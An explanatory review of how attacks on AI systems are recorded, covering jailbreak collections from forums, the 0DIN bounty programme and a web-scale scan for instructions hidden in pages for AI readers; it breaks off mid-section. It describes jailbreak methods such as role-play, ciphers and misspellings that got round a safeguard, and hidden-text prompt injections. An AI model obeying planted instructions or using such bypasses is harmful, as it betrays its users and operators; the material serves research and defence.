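# Tracking attacks on AI systems over time: observatories, shared catalogues and their limits

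## What is recorded when an AI system is attacked

A language model is a program that takes in text, called a prompt, and produces more text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Companies build chatbots, search assistants and coding tools on such models. Many now also connect a model to other software so it can open web pages, send email or place orders. They call the resulting system an AI agent. An attack on an AI system is a deliberate effort to make it behave against the wishes of the people who built it, run it or use it.

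Security teams, academic researchers and volunteers collect these attacks, mainly in observatories and catalogues. An observatory is an ongoing effort that records dated attacks by a repeatable method, such as searching a fresh copy of the same web archive every month, so that readers can compare one period with another. A company's one-off weekend hacking contest is not an observatory because it isn't repeated. A catalogue organises attack techniques, flaws or incidents under fixed categories and identifiers, which people can use to classify the attacks that observatories record.

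*OllamaDrama* (Elzer, Johansen and Vasilomanolakis, 2026) divides AI security into attacks with AI, defence with AI and attacks against AI. A fraudster who uses a chatbot to draft convincing emails is attacking with AI, and a bank that uses a model to sort its security alerts is defending with AI. In an attack against AI, the target is the AI system itself.

Published reports often mix attacks with AI and attacks against it, partly because one event can be both. Someone who tricks a chatbot into writing a fraudulent email has attacked an AI system in order to attack somebody else with it. Elzer and colleagues recorded a similar overlap on their decoy servers, where visitors tried to download "abliterated" models, whose weights have been altered so that they no longer refuse requests. The researchers classed this as preparation for later misuse. MITRE ATLAS, a widely used catalogue from the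 US non-profit organisation MITRE, adds to the confusion because it covers both kinds of attack. A headline total of "AI attacks" can therefore rise because criminals write more of their email with chatbots, even if attacks on chatbots do not become more frequent.

### Three targets

A jailbreak is a prompt by which a user tries to make a model produce what its developer trained it to refuse. For example, if a homework helper is trained not to give pupils finished essays, a pupil might ask it to play a character who reads one aloud. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a terminology published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, explain that such tricks can work because training a model to follow instructions conflicts with training it to refuse some of them, and role-play exploits that conflict. Other jailbreaks put the request into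 a form, such as a rare language or a cipher, that the model can process but that its safety training did not cover.

Attackers also target the content that an AI system reads. In an indirect prompt injection, an attacker places instructions in a web page, email or document so that the system follows them instead of its user's. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C gives the example of a job applicant who hides a line in a CV telling any AI that screens it to approve the candidate for interview. The applicant needs no access to the recruiter's software. In a jailbreak, the attacker is the system's own user, whereas an indirect injection comes from a third party and, as Vassilev and colleagues point out, often harms the user.

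"Prompt injection" without "indirect" is a broader term for any attack that exploits the mixing of untrusted text with instructions from a more trusted party, such as an application's designer. The untrusted text can also come from the user, so the term is used loosely. Willison (2024), a software developer, complained that people keep writing "prompt injection" when they mean "jailbreaking". The techniques also overlap. Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, found jailbreak-style language in 43% of the instructions they discovered on web pages. A collection labelled as one type of attack may well contain many examples of the other.

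The third target is the server, the computer on which the model runs. A hobbyist might run a model at home with Ollama, a popular program that requires no password by default, and a stranger who finds the machine on the internet might ask it to multiply seven by eight. Simple sums like this are harmless, and they were the most common prompts that Elzer and colleagues received, probably because a sum is an easy way to check whether a machine answers and what kind of model it holds. More harmful visitors use up the owner's computing time or exploit an ordinary software flaw to look for files, and some of these attacks never involve the model.

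### From attempt to incident

What an observer can record about an attack depends heavily on where they observe it from. In an invented example, the owner of a small online shop that sells kettles adds a line to a product page, in white letters on a white background, telling any AI that reads the page to rank this kettle above all others.

An instruction planted in a web page to attack AI systems is an attempt, meaning an attack that somebody has tried, even if no AI ever visits the page. Anyone who reads the page's source code can find the instruction, so these attempts are easy to collect in bulk. Khodayari and colleagues searched 1.2 billion web addresses, added results from two search engines for internet-connected machines, and confirmed about 15,400 planted instructions. A search like this provides the text of the instruction and the date the page was copied, but not who has read the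 page since. The motive can also be unclear. Google's *AI threats in the wild* (2026), an account of a similar search, lists pranks and well-meant guidance for AI summaries alongside attempts at theft and vandalism. Most of the raw matches in that search were articles about the attack.

A shopper asks her AI assistant to compare kettles. The assistant reads the page and puts the shop's kettle first. The attack has now succeeded, because the system did what the attacker wanted. The shop's owner may never learn of it, and neither will anyone who scans the web, but the company that runs the assistant can see it if it keeps the right logs. David C suggests that operators consider storing the model's full input and output and every use of outside tools, and adds that failed tool calls may expose an attacker who is still refining the method. The logs are not enough on their own, since a biased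 ranking looks much like an unbiased one until somebody compares it with the text of the page.

Outside researchers can only estimate how often such a line would work. Khodayari and colleagues ran 5,200 controlled trials in which 13 models had to summarise pages containing planted instructions. Compliance reached 8% among smaller models that received the page as plain text, and fell to between 0.2% and 1.1% when the models could see the page's structure. These rates give reason to doubt that the 15,400 attempts produced anywhere near 15,400 successes. But researchers cannot calculate the actual number from them, because nobody outside the operating companies knows how many assistants read the pages or what permissions they had.

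The shopper then lets her assistant place the order and pays twice the going price for a poor kettle. This is an incident, meaning an attack that caused or nearly caused harm in real use. It would also count if she had noticed the price in the basket and cancelled. She and her bank can see the payment, but to her it is a bad purchase, and nothing on her screen points to a hidden sentence. To establish what happened, somebody would have to combine the text of the page, the assistant's log and the bill. Different people hold these records and have no routine reason to compare them. By then, the page's owner may also have deleted the hidden sentence.

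### Practices borrowed from software security

Most projects that track attacks on AI copy a practice from conventional computer security, which has decades of experience in describing attacks so that strangers can use each other's work.

The best-known catalogue of software flaws is Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), which MITRE has operated since 1999. It gives each publicly known flaw a unique identifier containing a year and a serial number. Two companies that cite the same identifier know they mean the same flaw, and an administrator can look up which versions of a program contain it. The system also works well for the servers that run AI models. Some visitors to the decoys run by Elzer and colleagues tried to exploit CVE-2024-39722, a flaw in Ollama that lets an outsider probe for files on the machine.

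MITRE ATT&CK, public since 2015, catalogues what intruders do once they have chosen a victim, whichever flaw they use. It sorts their behaviour into tactics, which are goals, and techniques for achieving them. For example, guessing passwords by machine is a technique for the tactic of obtaining passwords. Analysts at different firms can then describe two break-ins in the same terms, even if the intruders used different programs. ATLAS applies the same scheme to attacks on AI systems.

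A honeypot is a decoy service with no legitimate users, so any contact with it is suspect. Security researchers have long put fake web servers and industrial controls on the internet to see who connects to them, and they have recently begun to build decoys that imitate AI services. A low-interaction honeypot gives little more than fixed replies. A high-interaction one offers the full functions of a real system and can keep an intruder busy for longer, but it costs more and carries more risk. Not all contact is hostile, because research projects and search engines that map the internet also connect to honeypots.

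Banking and other sectors that the United States depends on began setting up information sharing and analysis centers (ISACs) in the late 1990s. A member that suffers an attack passes on indicators, which are observable signs such as a network address or the fingerprint of a malicious file, and the other members search their own systems for them. This works as long as the attacker reuses the same address or file. Organisations that collect reports of attacks on AI have adopted the idea, and their indicators include phrases from prompts.

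### What language models change

David C contrasts prompt injection with SQL injection, an older and superficially similar attack. SQL is a language for querying databases. If a badly written website inserts a visitor's text directly into a database command, the visitor can type a fragment of a command and the database may run it. Programmers prevent this with parameterised queries, which fix the command in advance and leave a slot for the visitor's text. The database never interprets anything in the slot as an instruction. SQL injection first drew attention in the 1990s and peaked around 2010, and he says it is now rare on websites.

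A language model has no separate slot for data. It receives the operator's instructions and the text of the shop's page as one sequence, and predicts the next piece of text from all of it. Developers can mark the page's text as data and train the model to give it less weight, which makes the model less likely to obey instructions on the page but doesn't rule it out. David C concludes that prompt injection may never be fully mitigated in the way that SQL injection was. This is a judgement about how present models work, not a proof, but it matters for record-keeping because an old prompt injection may work again on next year's product, whereas an entry about an old SQL flaw is mostly history once the fix is in place.

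The attack is also written in ordinary language. A computer can match a malicious file exactly by its fingerprint, but the shop's owner could phrase the hidden line in endless ways, and a filter for one phrasing would miss the others. Actual attackers seem to vary their wording less than they could. Khodayari and colleagues found that 54 templates accounted for 95% of their cases. But they found these cases by searching for 3,963 known phrases and variants, so they were more likely to find attacks that used familiar wording.

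Whether an attack succeeds also depends partly on chance. Most systems pick each next word partly at random, to a degree set by a number called the temperature, so a prompt that is refused now may be answered a minute later, and an attacker can simply ask again. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) reported that the mean rate of such flips between refusing and complying was 19.4% at temperature 1 and still 7.8% at temperature 0, the setting meant to remove the randomness. In *The Great Pretender*, Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026) describe a jailbreak prompt that worked in 5 of 10 tries on the model they had generated it for, although the method behind it had a published success rate of 80% against a newer commercial system.

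Part of the variation comes from the measurement. Researchers usually use a second model, the judge, to decide whether an answer is harmful. When Monteuuis and colleagues required ten harmful verdicts in a row instead of one, success rates fell by 12 to 24 percentage points. They traced the entire drop to randomness in the judge, because the drop disappeared when they set the judge's temperature to zero. A record showing only that a prompt "worked" is therefore weaker evidence than it looks, and one failed attempt to reproduce the result does not refute it. *The Instability of Safety* recommends at least three samples for each prompt.

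The operator of an AI system often cannot close a case by issuing a patch, as a software company would, although flaws in server software can have ordinary fixes. *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* (Gavish, 2026) describes what Google does instead. Google's staff reproduce each new attack, check it against those they already have, file it by technique and impact, generate variants of it by machine and retrain their detectors on the result. They can block a particular pattern within the existing rules while the slower retraining goes on. Gavish reports that attacks now succeed less often, but he is writing about his own employer's product and gives no rate.

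David C puts more weight on limiting the damage by using conventional software outside the model to restrict what the system can do. An assistant that cannot pay without the shopper's consent would still rank the overpriced kettle first, but she could refuse to buy it. If many operators added that restriction, the number of incidents could fall while the numbers of attempts and successes stayed the same.

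## Collecting attack prompts from forums, prompt sites and bounty reports

Many people who write jailbreaks want others to see them, so they post them on Reddit, in Discord chat groups and on websites that collect prompts. Anyone can copy these posts, which makes them easier to collect than attacks that leave traces only in a company's logs. A researcher who finds a posted prompt usually knows that its author claims it worked, but not how many people have used it. Other authors sell their jailbreaks to bug bounty programmes, which pay outsiders for reporting flaws, and the resulting collections are quite different from those built from public posts.

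### From a post to a dated record

Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023) collected prompts posted on public forums between December 2022 and December 2023, and describe the process in detail in *Do Anything Now*. The title refers to "DAN", an early and much-copied jailbreak that told ChatGPT to play a character without rules.

The researchers ranked Reddit forums by how many posts mentioned "ChatGPT" and kept three, including one devoted to jailbreaks. They searched a directory of Discord chat communities for the same word, inspected the 20 largest and kept six. They also added three prompt websites and two existing datasets, for a total of 14 sources. Searching for "ChatGPT" favours attacks on one product, though that product dominated at the time. Uploaders to FlowGPT, a prompt site, have to name a target model, and for about 90% of the jailbreaks they named GPT-3.5, an early model behind ChatGPT.

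Next they downloaded the posts, mostly from public archives of Reddit. They kept posts that users had labelled with tags such as "Jailbreak", wrote pattern-matching rules to extract the prompt from each post, and had two people check the results. The largest forum supplied 163,549 posts but only 176 jailbreaks, because most people there were asking questions or sharing news.

The same tags separated attack prompts from ordinary ones. Of the 15,140 prompts collected, 1,405 (9.3%) counted as jailbreaks. To check the labels, three people independently classified 200 prompts from each group. Their agreement was 0.925, on a scale where 1 is complete agreement and 0 is chance. But on the largest forum the researchers had extracted prompts only from tagged posts, so the check could not include untagged jailbreaks there. Replacing the tags with an automatic filter would be difficult, since many jailbreaks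 closely resemble harmless prompts for role-playing games.

Removing duplicates takes more judgement. Suppose a pupil posts a jailbreak for a homework helper on Discord, and someone copies it to a prompt site after changing the character's name. A collector has to decide whether this is one attack or two. Shen and colleagues compared prompts by edit distance, the number of single-character changes needed to turn one text into another, and grouped similar prompts into 131 families, which they call "communities". They seem to have kept copies that appeared on several platforms, because the counts for the 14 sources add up exactly to the total of 1,405. Copies are useful for following how a jailbreak spreads, but they make 1,405 too high as a count of distinct attacks.

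Collectors usually date a prompt by its earliest known post, which can be well after its invention. One family of prompts took 109 days to get from Discord to the prompt websites and 142 days to reach Reddit, so a collector who watched only Reddit would have dated it almost five months late. Its creators had asked readers on Discord not to share it publicly, to avoid detection.

Large collections sometimes lose the dates of their prompts. *SoK* (2025) describes JailbreakDB, which merges 445,752 jailbreak prompts from 48 sources. Its five columns hold two kinds of prompt text, a label for jailbreak or harmless, the source and the tactic, but no date. Anyone comparing one year with another has to go back to the original sources.

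### A year of posts about ChatGPT

Amateurs wrote most of the jailbreak prompts Shen and colleagues found. Of the 803 accounts that posted one, 79% did so only once. Another 28 kept working on jailbreaks for more than 100 days, and the most productive account refined and shared 36 prompts over 250 days on three Discord servers.

Most families also stopped being shared quickly. About nine in ten had fewer than nine prompts, and these small families averaged 42 days and two accounts. The 11 larger ones averaged 208 days, 24 accounts and seven sources. These periods run from the first post to the last, so they measure how long people shared a jailbreak, which may be longer or shorter than the time it worked.

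To test whether the prompts worked, the researchers took five from each of the 11 larger families and combined them with 390 questions on subjects that OpenAI's usage policy prohibited. They asked each question five times with each prompt, which made 107,250 trials, and ran the set on six models. The March 2023 version of GPT-3.5 answered 68.5% of the questions with a jailbreak and 41.0% without one. The difference varied by subject. The model already answered 97% of the questions on political lobbying without a jailbreak, while the prompts raised the rate for questions on illegal activity from 5% to 52%.

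Shen and colleagues then repeated the test on two later versions of the same model. The average success rate was still 67.1% in June 2023 but fell to 10.3% in the version of 6 November. That version refused even to add one and one if a jailbreak accompanied the sum. The researchers inferred that OpenAI had added an undisclosed safeguard against the jailbreaks themselves. Misspelling 10% of the words was enough to get round it, raising the success rate of the best prompt from 47.7% to 85.7%.

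A collection that nobody retests will contain a mixture of working and obsolete attacks. Shen and colleagues published the final version of their paper in December 2024, when even their newest prompts were a year old. In October 2025, *Machine Learning for Detection and Analysis of Novel LLM Jailbreaks* still used the same 1,405 prompts as one of the sources for its detector. Old attacks are fine as part of a training set, but they can't show what people were posting in 2025.

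One of the 14 sources was JailbreakChat, a website built by Alex Albert, whom Fortune (2023) profiled as a 22-year-old computer science student with a talent for jailbreaks. Albert introduced the site on Product Hunt's *Jailbreak Chat* page as a place to gather and share ChatGPT prompts, which visitors could copy and vote up or down. The votes were an easy way to gauge effectiveness, but visitors were not all asking the same question or using the same version of the model. A prompt could also keep a high score after it stopped working. Shen and colleagues took 79 prompts from the site, dated February to May 2023, and report that it stopped updating after May. The prompts stayed in use in research, where others built a dated test set from them.

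### Attempts to automate the work

*PrompTrend* (Gasmi, Guesmi and colleagues, 2025) describes a system designed to collect attack prompts continuously. Separate programs check Reddit, Discord, X and the code-sharing site GitHub every hour. A first filter scores each post against a list of 127 security terms. A language model then assesses whether the posts that pass describe a relevant attack. To remove duplicates, the system compares numerical representations of the prompts' meaning, which should catch rewordings that edit distance would miss.

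The paper says its filters reduce 2.1 million posts a day to 43,000 candidates and then to 2,800 distinct attacks, which would yield roughly 400,000 attacks over five months. But the dataset behind its results, collected from January to May 2025, had 352 candidates, and only 198 prompts remained after the researchers dropped files they could not process and removed duplicates. The daily figures look more like a description of what the system was meant to handle than what it collected. Of the 198 prompts, 85 came from Discord, 62 from Reddit, 36 from GitHub, 15 from security forums and none from X.

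The researchers rewrote each prompt in 71 ways, for example by translating it or adding an emotional appeal, and sent the variants to nine commercial models from OpenAI and Anthropic. Only 2.0% of attempts produced harmful content, ranging from 0.6% for GPT-4.5 to 4.1% for Claude 4 Sonnet. Another 44.9% received ambiguous or partly compliant answers, so a different definition of success could have changed the overall rate considerably. Prompts from Discord succeeded more often (2.8%) than those from GitHub (1.3%).

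Gasmi and colleagues conclude that psychological manipulation by online communities is the dominant threat. Their most successful rewrite, which added emotional manipulation, worked 4.9% of the time, against 2.7% for a standard text encoding. But the researchers added the manipulation and the encoding themselves, so the comparison is better evidence of the models' weaknesses than of what people on Discord do. They also classed 52% of the original Discord prompts as psychological, which supports their conclusion more strongly.

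Some of the paper's figures are inconsistent. It reports 199,368 test runs and attributes the excess over the planned number to retries after technical failures. But that total is exactly 312 × 71 × 9, and 312 is the number of prompts before duplicates were removed. The duplicates were therefore probably tested too, so a prompt that had been copied often would count several times.

The risk score has similar problems. It was designed to combine six factors, including how fast a prompt spreads and how long it keeps working after the models are updated, but the study used only three: potential harm, technical sophistication and popularity in the community. Prompts rated as low risk succeeded 11.3% of the time and those rated as moderate 16.9%, which is hard to reconcile with an overall rate of 2.0%. The numbers would make sense if a rewritten prompt counted as successful whenever it worked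 on any of the nine models, but the paper does not explain the difference. The researchers also moved the boundaries between risk levels after finding that their highest-scoring prompts succeeded less often than those scoring just below them, so the 78% accuracy they report for the score should be tested on new prompts.

PrompTrend was designed to retest every prompt after 7, 30, 90 and 180 days, but the retests had not started when the paper was published. It would be an observatory if it ran as planned, but so far it has produced only a single survey.

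Creo, Castro Fernandez and Cebrian (July 2025) instead analysed more than 2 million real conversations with chatbots, some of them from communities dedicated to jailbreaking. Conversations show what people typed, including failed attempts they wouldn't bother to post. But few outsiders can obtain them in bulk, whereas anyone can read a forum.

Accounts from 2026 describe a jailbreak trade that has spread to less open platforms. Ryan Aliapoulios of Open Measures, a service for tracking activity across online platforms, told IT Brew in *Research on AI jailbreakers reveals where they go to sell their wares* that people discover jailbreaks on 4chan, develop them together on Discord and sell them on Telegram. He thinks they advertise on X, though he called this "more a subjective interpretation than a data one". The article gives no counts, so it can't be compared with the figures of Shen and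 colleagues. In June 2026 the security company ZeroFox reported in its *Flash Report* that a Telegram channel was offering jailbreaks for recent Claude models. ZeroFox rightly calls them "alleged" jailbreaks, since an advertisement is not evidence that the product works. Collectors also can't see the prompts being sold unless they buy them.

### Selling a jailbreak to 0DIN

Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, runs the 0Day Investigative Network (0DIN), a bounty programme for AI flaws. Its submission portal opened in October 2024, according to 0DIN (2024).

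Under its October 2026 terms, 0DIN recommends that a researcher first send a short outline of the flaw and the models it affects. Staff reply within three working days, saying whether the flaw qualifies and roughly what it might earn. The researcher can then submit the full report. 0DIN's *Bug Bounty Program QuickStart Guide* asks for the exact prompts, the model's replies, the model and interface used, and any supporting screenshots. The report must also identify the "security boundary" that failed, meaning the rule the model should have followed. Staff try to confirm the flaw within two weeks, and the researcher must keep it confidential in the meantime.

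0DIN uses five standard tests to compare jailbreaks. Two concern illegal drugs, one a chemical weapon, one a biological weapon and one the reproduction of a copyrighted novel. Researchers apply their own method to one of these subjects and record the answer. In the copyright test, the score is the percentage of word sequences that overlap between the answer and a passage from the book, and the pass mark is 80%. The other four tests check for particular technical content, with a pass mark of 70%. Fixed criteria like these should give steadier results than the second-model judges that Monteuuis and colleagues found erratic. However, these criteria measure whether the expected content is present, and an answer could contain all of it and still be wrong.

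0DIN now requires a jailbreak to work on at least two of the tested subjects. Its *Research* page describes a severity score from 0 to 10, which depends on how many models a jailbreak works on and how easily it transfers from one subject to another. This favours general methods over a lucky phrasing that gets an answer to one question.

Once 0DIN and the researcher have agreed a contract, 0DIN tries to notify the company that makes the model. It publishes a flaw in a model only after deciding, at its sole discretion, that the flaw no longer materially affects mainstream models, so a jailbreak that still works on them could stay unpublished indefinitely. For flaws in applications, it gives a company that responds up to 120 days. The dates on published jailbreaks therefore partly reflect the pace of repairs, and a rise in publications one month doesn't necessarily mean that attacks rose that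 month.

0DIN releases its public record as a new file every week, according to Thal (2026) in *Public Disclosures Corpus on Hugging Face and Mozilla Data Collective*. The record is fairly thin, as most entries give only the type of flaw, the affected model, the finder's name and a summary. A small group of approved entries also includes the prompts, the model's replies, variations for different industries and signatures (rules for detecting the attack). Each file has a timestamp, so researchers can at least see what 0DIN added and when.

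According to 0DIN, each finding in its subscriber feed comes with sample prompts and replies, a classification of the technique, an explanation of why it worked, and test results that include its sensitivity to temperature. Subscribers can also get signatures and, for some findings, a ready-made test to run on their own systems. The free plan covers the dashboard, basic information about each report and downloadable packs of tests, but not the prompts and replies.

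0DIN's feed contains attacks on commercial models that come from its own researchers and from people seeking a reward. 0DIN advertises the feed as showing "the exact tactics being used against deployed models (not simulations)", but the attacks' success is not evidence that criminals use the same prompts. A security team can still learn from the feed which weaknesses exist.

### Popular prompts and paid prompts

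Forum collections favour jailbreaks that people like to copy, but popularity was a weak guide to effectiveness when Shen and colleagues tested 129 prompts from the smaller families. These succeeded in 64.4% of trials on GPT-3.5, compared with 68.5% for the popular ones, and 16 of them succeeded more than 95% of the time. A collector who follows only the most shared prompts would miss some very effective ones. Popularity is still useful information, because a mediocre jailbreak that thousands of people can find may cause more trouble than an excellent one that only one person uses.

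The reports a bounty programme receives depend on what it pays for. A June 2026 version of 0DIN's *Program Scope* offered $15,000 for extracting a model's internal parameters but only $500 to $1,000 for a jailbreak. It also listed $100 for getting a model to reveal its system prompt, the hidden instructions from its operator, but marked this as unavailable for every model on the list. Jailbreaks about illegal drugs did not qualify for most of the Anthropic models. If reports on that subject stopped, the most likely explanation would be that nobody could earn money from them. Similarly, 0DIN's decision to accept attacks on AI agents should produce more reports about agents, whether or not such attacks have become more common.

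The programme also discourages duplicate reports. For a low-severity flaw, the second person to report it gets half the reward, the third gets a fifth, and anyone later shares the credit but gets no money. This is sensible for a buyer, who needs each jailbreak only once, but researchers studying attacks would also like to know how many people found it independently. A forum archive can sometimes show this.

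0DIN accepts only flaws that are not yet public, so a jailbreak already posted on Reddit does not qualify. That rule alone should keep the overlap between the bounty and forum records small. Ecologists estimate the size of an animal population by catching animals in two rounds and counting how many appear in both. The same method would fail to estimate the total number of attacks, because the rule keeps attacks in the forum records out of the bounty records.

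Bounty reports and forum prompts probably differ in technique as well. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026) collected 28 jailbreaks from Anthropic's bounty programme, British and American government institutes and academic papers. Nineteen used ciphers to disguise the request and the answer, whereas the best-known forum prompts rely on role-play. The researchers chose the jailbreaks to cover a range of techniques, so 19 out of 28 is not an estimate of how common ciphers are. A cipher can disguise almost any question, so it suits programmes that look for general methods. Anthropic's *Model safety bug bounty program* page, for example, defines a "universal" jailbreak as one that works reliably across a wide range of prompts.

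Outsiders often can't tell which submissions a bounty programme has rejected. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* says that most developers with a reporting scheme demand overly broad confidentiality agreements and grade submissions by criteria they don't explain. 0DIN, however, publishes its tests, pass marks and exclusions, so readers can work out some of what is missing from its record.

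## Scanning the public web for instructions planted for AI systems

People often post jailbreaks openly, but someone who plants an instruction for AI systems in a web page usually hopes that human visitors will overlook it, so collectors have to search the pages directly. Khodayari and colleagues searched about half of one month's copy of the public web and found planted instructions on roughly eight pages in every million.

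### From 1.2 billion pages to 31,206 matches

Visiting that many websites directly would have put a load on their servers, so the researchers used Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. The archive finds pages through its earlier crawls and through websites' site maps and news feeds. According to Common Crawl's *October 2025 Crawl Archive Now Available* (2025), that month's edition contained 2.61 billion pages from 47 million hosts. A host is the server name in a web address, such as blog.example.com, and usually corresponds to one website. Khodayari and colleagues divided the archive's files among 50 parallel processes and stopped each one after 25 million addresses. This gave them 1.2 billion pages (46% of the edition) from 24.8 million hosts (53%).

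The archive can miss servers that no other site links to. To find some of these, the researchers also queried Censys and Shodan, two search engines that contact machines across the internet by their numerical addresses and record the replies. This added 3,346 results. The researchers retrieved only replies that contained a suspicious phrase, so these results can't show how common such phrases are.

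Khodayari and colleagues searched for fixed phrases because running an AI classifier over a billion pages would have cost too much. They took a first set from research papers, industry reports and published demonstrations. Many of these phrases tell a model to ignore its earlier instructions. They then substituted alternatives, such as "commands" for "instructions", which brought the total to 3,963 phrases.

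The researchers used the Aho–Corasick algorithm to search each page for all 3,963 phrases at once, because checking for them one at a time would also have been too slow. The algorithm first arranges the phrases in a tree, where phrases with the same opening letters share a branch. It then scans the page letter by letter, following a branch for as long as the letters match. When they stop matching, it jumps to another branch that fits the last few letters, so it never has to reread the page. The time it needs depends on the length of the page and hardly at all on the number of phrases.

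The collection took about four weeks. It produced 27,860 matches from Common Crawl, 2,805 from Censys and 541 from Shodan, or 31,206 in all.

### Separating attacks from articles about them

A phrase search can't distinguish a planted instruction from an article that quotes one. An article that warns about planted instructions will usually quote at least one, and a thorough article may quote dozens. Planted instructions are rare and security writers have published a great deal about them, so articles can easily outnumber attacks among the matches. Most of Google's raw matches were articles, including research papers and educational blog posts.

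A 2026 report by Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, would be especially hard for such a search to classify. It quotes phrases from real attacks and begins with a note telling AI agents not to follow them. The note is also an instruction to AI systems, but it is meant to protect them.

Khodayari and colleagues recorded up to 1,000 characters of text around each match, along with its position in the page's code, and grouped matches with the same text and position. They labelled a random sample of 1,000 groups to learn what harmless matches looked like, and gave the same labels to other matches in similar surroundings. For the rest, they opened representative pages in a browser, then reviewed the remaining matches one by one. They counted a match if it worked as an instruction to an AI system rather than merely describing or quoting one. Two people divided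 the matches between them, and the team cross-checked 200 from each person's share.

The researchers confirmed 15,387 cases, or 49% of the matches. This percentage makes phrase searching look more accurate than it is, because they automatically accepted every match in an HTTP header. Headers are technical information that a server sends ahead of a page, and browsers don't display them. The rule is sensible, since nobody publishes articles in headers, but it accounts for 7,887 cases, more than half of the total. Outside the headers, only 7,500 of 23,319 matches passed the review. About two-thirds were false alarms, which is consistent with Google's experience.

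### What the instructions ask for

Khodayari and colleagues classified the cases by aim, using software to group instructions with similar meanings before two people read and labelled each group. The largest category, with 8,894 cases, is disruption. Most of these are instructions to produce useless output, such as random numbers or a word repeated millions of times. Only 157 contain commands that could do real damage, for example by deleting a database, if an AI system had the means and permission to run them.

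Another 4,093 cases are meant to protect content from scrapers, which are programs that copy websites in bulk, often to supply training data for AI models. Some assert copyright, and others forbid the reuse of personal information.

In 3,096 cases, the aim is to find out whether a visitor is an AI. An employer might add a line to a job advertisement telling any AI that writes an application to begin with a particular phrase. A human applicant would ignore the line, so the phrase reveals that an AI wrote the application. Other instructions in this category direct the AI to a web address where the site's owner can record its visit.

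Promotion accounts for 1,521 cases, including 502 that demand positive reviews and 48 that recommend a job candidate. In 2,632 cases, the researchers could tell that the instruction was meant to override the AI's task, but not what its author wanted.

Attempts to steal data are very rare, with 13 cases on 10 hosts. Nine ask for the system prompt, and four ask for secrets such as the keys that give programs access to online services. One also asks for a limerick about cheese, so at least that one does not look like the work of a professional criminal.

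These categories add up to 20,249, well over the number of cases, because one instruction can have several aims. For example, a site's owner might tell a scraper that it has no permission to copy the page and must return random numbers instead. Khodayari and colleagues call disruption "offensive" and content protection "defensive", but the two often occur together. They found disruptive instructions on 1,864 of the 2,042 affected hosts and protective ones on 1,795, so at least 1,617 hosts had both.

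Many of the people who planted disruptive instructions were therefore probably trying to keep scrapers away. The authorship of the text supports this reading, since 78% of the cases were in a site's own content and only 20% were in material that others had placed on a platform. Such instructions are still attacks on AI systems, but describing them as 15,387 attempted crimes would be misleading.

### Hidden from whom?

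About 70% of the instructions were in places that browsers don't display. Besides the 7,887 in headers, the researchers found 1,996 in structured data, the machine-readable descriptions that websites provide for search engines. Another 675 were in comments, which are notes in a page's code, and 221 were in metadata such as the page's title or description.

The remaining 4,608 were in ordinary page elements, where a visitor might see them. In January 2026 the researchers opened these pages in an automated browser to check, and classed 2,703 instructions as hidden and 236 as visible. They could not judge the others, because the instruction had gone or the page would not load. The most common ways of hiding text were to give it nearly the same colour as the background, cover it with another element or place it outside the visible part of the page. Adding these cases to the 70%, the researchers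 estimate that about 87% of planted instructions are invisible.

That figure may include text that wasn't meant to deceive anyone. Headers and structured data are normal places for messages to software, so an owner who puts a notice to scrapers there may not be trying to hide it. The researchers also counted text as hidden if its contrast with the background was below 4.5 to 1, the minimum that web accessibility guidelines recommend for ordinary text. Many people can read pale grey print that fails this test. But the most common combination of methods changed the text's size and colour and also covered it with something else, which is unlikely to happen by accident.

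### Counting cases, pages and hosts

Khodayari and colleagues also grouped the instructions by wording. They replaced numbers and random strings with placeholders, then assigned two instructions to the same template if their word overlap exceeded 0.75 on a scale from 0 to 1. This produced 363 templates, of which 144 occurred only once. The 54 most frequent cover 95% of the cases. However, how common a template looks depends on what one counts, as these five examples show.

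| What the instruction asks the AI to do | Cases | Pages | Hosts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Return random numbers | 3,504 | 2,722 | 373 |
| Tell a story on a given subject | 1,463 | 1,463 | 2 |
| Send the user to another website | 1,262 | 359 | 1 |
| Repeat a fixed text indefinitely | 1,023 | 1,019 | 1,018 |
| Trust this page above all other sources | 541 | 540 | 1 |

The request for a story appears in 43% more cases than the demand for endless repetition, but the demand for repetition appears on about 500 times as many hosts. The story requests probably come from one or two website owners who put the same line on every page.

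The number of hosts can also overstate or understate how many people planted instructions. The researchers found 1,022 instructions in a header named "X-LLM", spread over 1,017 hosts. These numbers are almost identical to those for the endless repetition, so the two are probably the same thing. A thousand website owners could have copied the line from each other, but a single hosting company or piece of server software could also have added it to a thousand machines. On a large marketplace, by contrast, hundreds of sellers may write their own instructions but share one host.

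The concentration in 54 templates is therefore weaker evidence that attackers copy each other than it first appears. Some copying seems likely, since 373 hosts carry requests for random numbers in nearly the same words. But five of the ten templates listed as most common appear on only one or two hosts each. These five account for 4,274 cases, 28% of the total, on at most six hosts. A filter that recognised their wording would remove more than a quarter of the cases but would be useful on very few websites.

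Prevalence can be calculated only from the Common Crawl results, because they are the only ones for which the researchers know how many pages they searched without finding anything. They confirmed 12,075 cases on 9,676 pages and 285 hosts. Out of 1.2 billion pages and 24.8 million hosts, that is 8.1 affected pages and 11.5 affected hosts per million.

In the summary of their paper, Khodayari and colleagues give the total from all three sources alongside the size of the Common Crawl sample. Dividing the first by the second gives 9.8 pages per million, which is only slightly too high, and 82 hosts per million, which is about seven times too high. The error is larger for hosts because most of the affected ones came from Censys and Shodan, where the researchers had searched for suspicious phrases.

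Even the correct host rate depends on how much of each website the researchers saw. They counted a host as affected if even one of its pages contained an instruction, so searching the other half of the archive would probably have raised the rate. A few individuals can also strongly affect the number of cases. One host had 2,180, or 18% of all cases from Common Crawl.

The rate of eight pages per million also doesn't measure the chance that an AI assistant will encounter a planted instruction on its next visit, because people and their assistants visit some websites far more than others. The researchers found lower rates among the 10,000 most popular domains and the highest rates among those ranked between 100,000th and one millionth. Job listings and shopping were partial exceptions, with raised rates even on some popular sites.

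### How often models obeyed

Khodayari and colleagues removed duplicate instructions, drew 100 at random and took one web page for each. They gave each of the 13 models every page to summarise in four input formats, making 5,200 trials. People, not a second model, then read each answer to check whether it followed the planted instruction.

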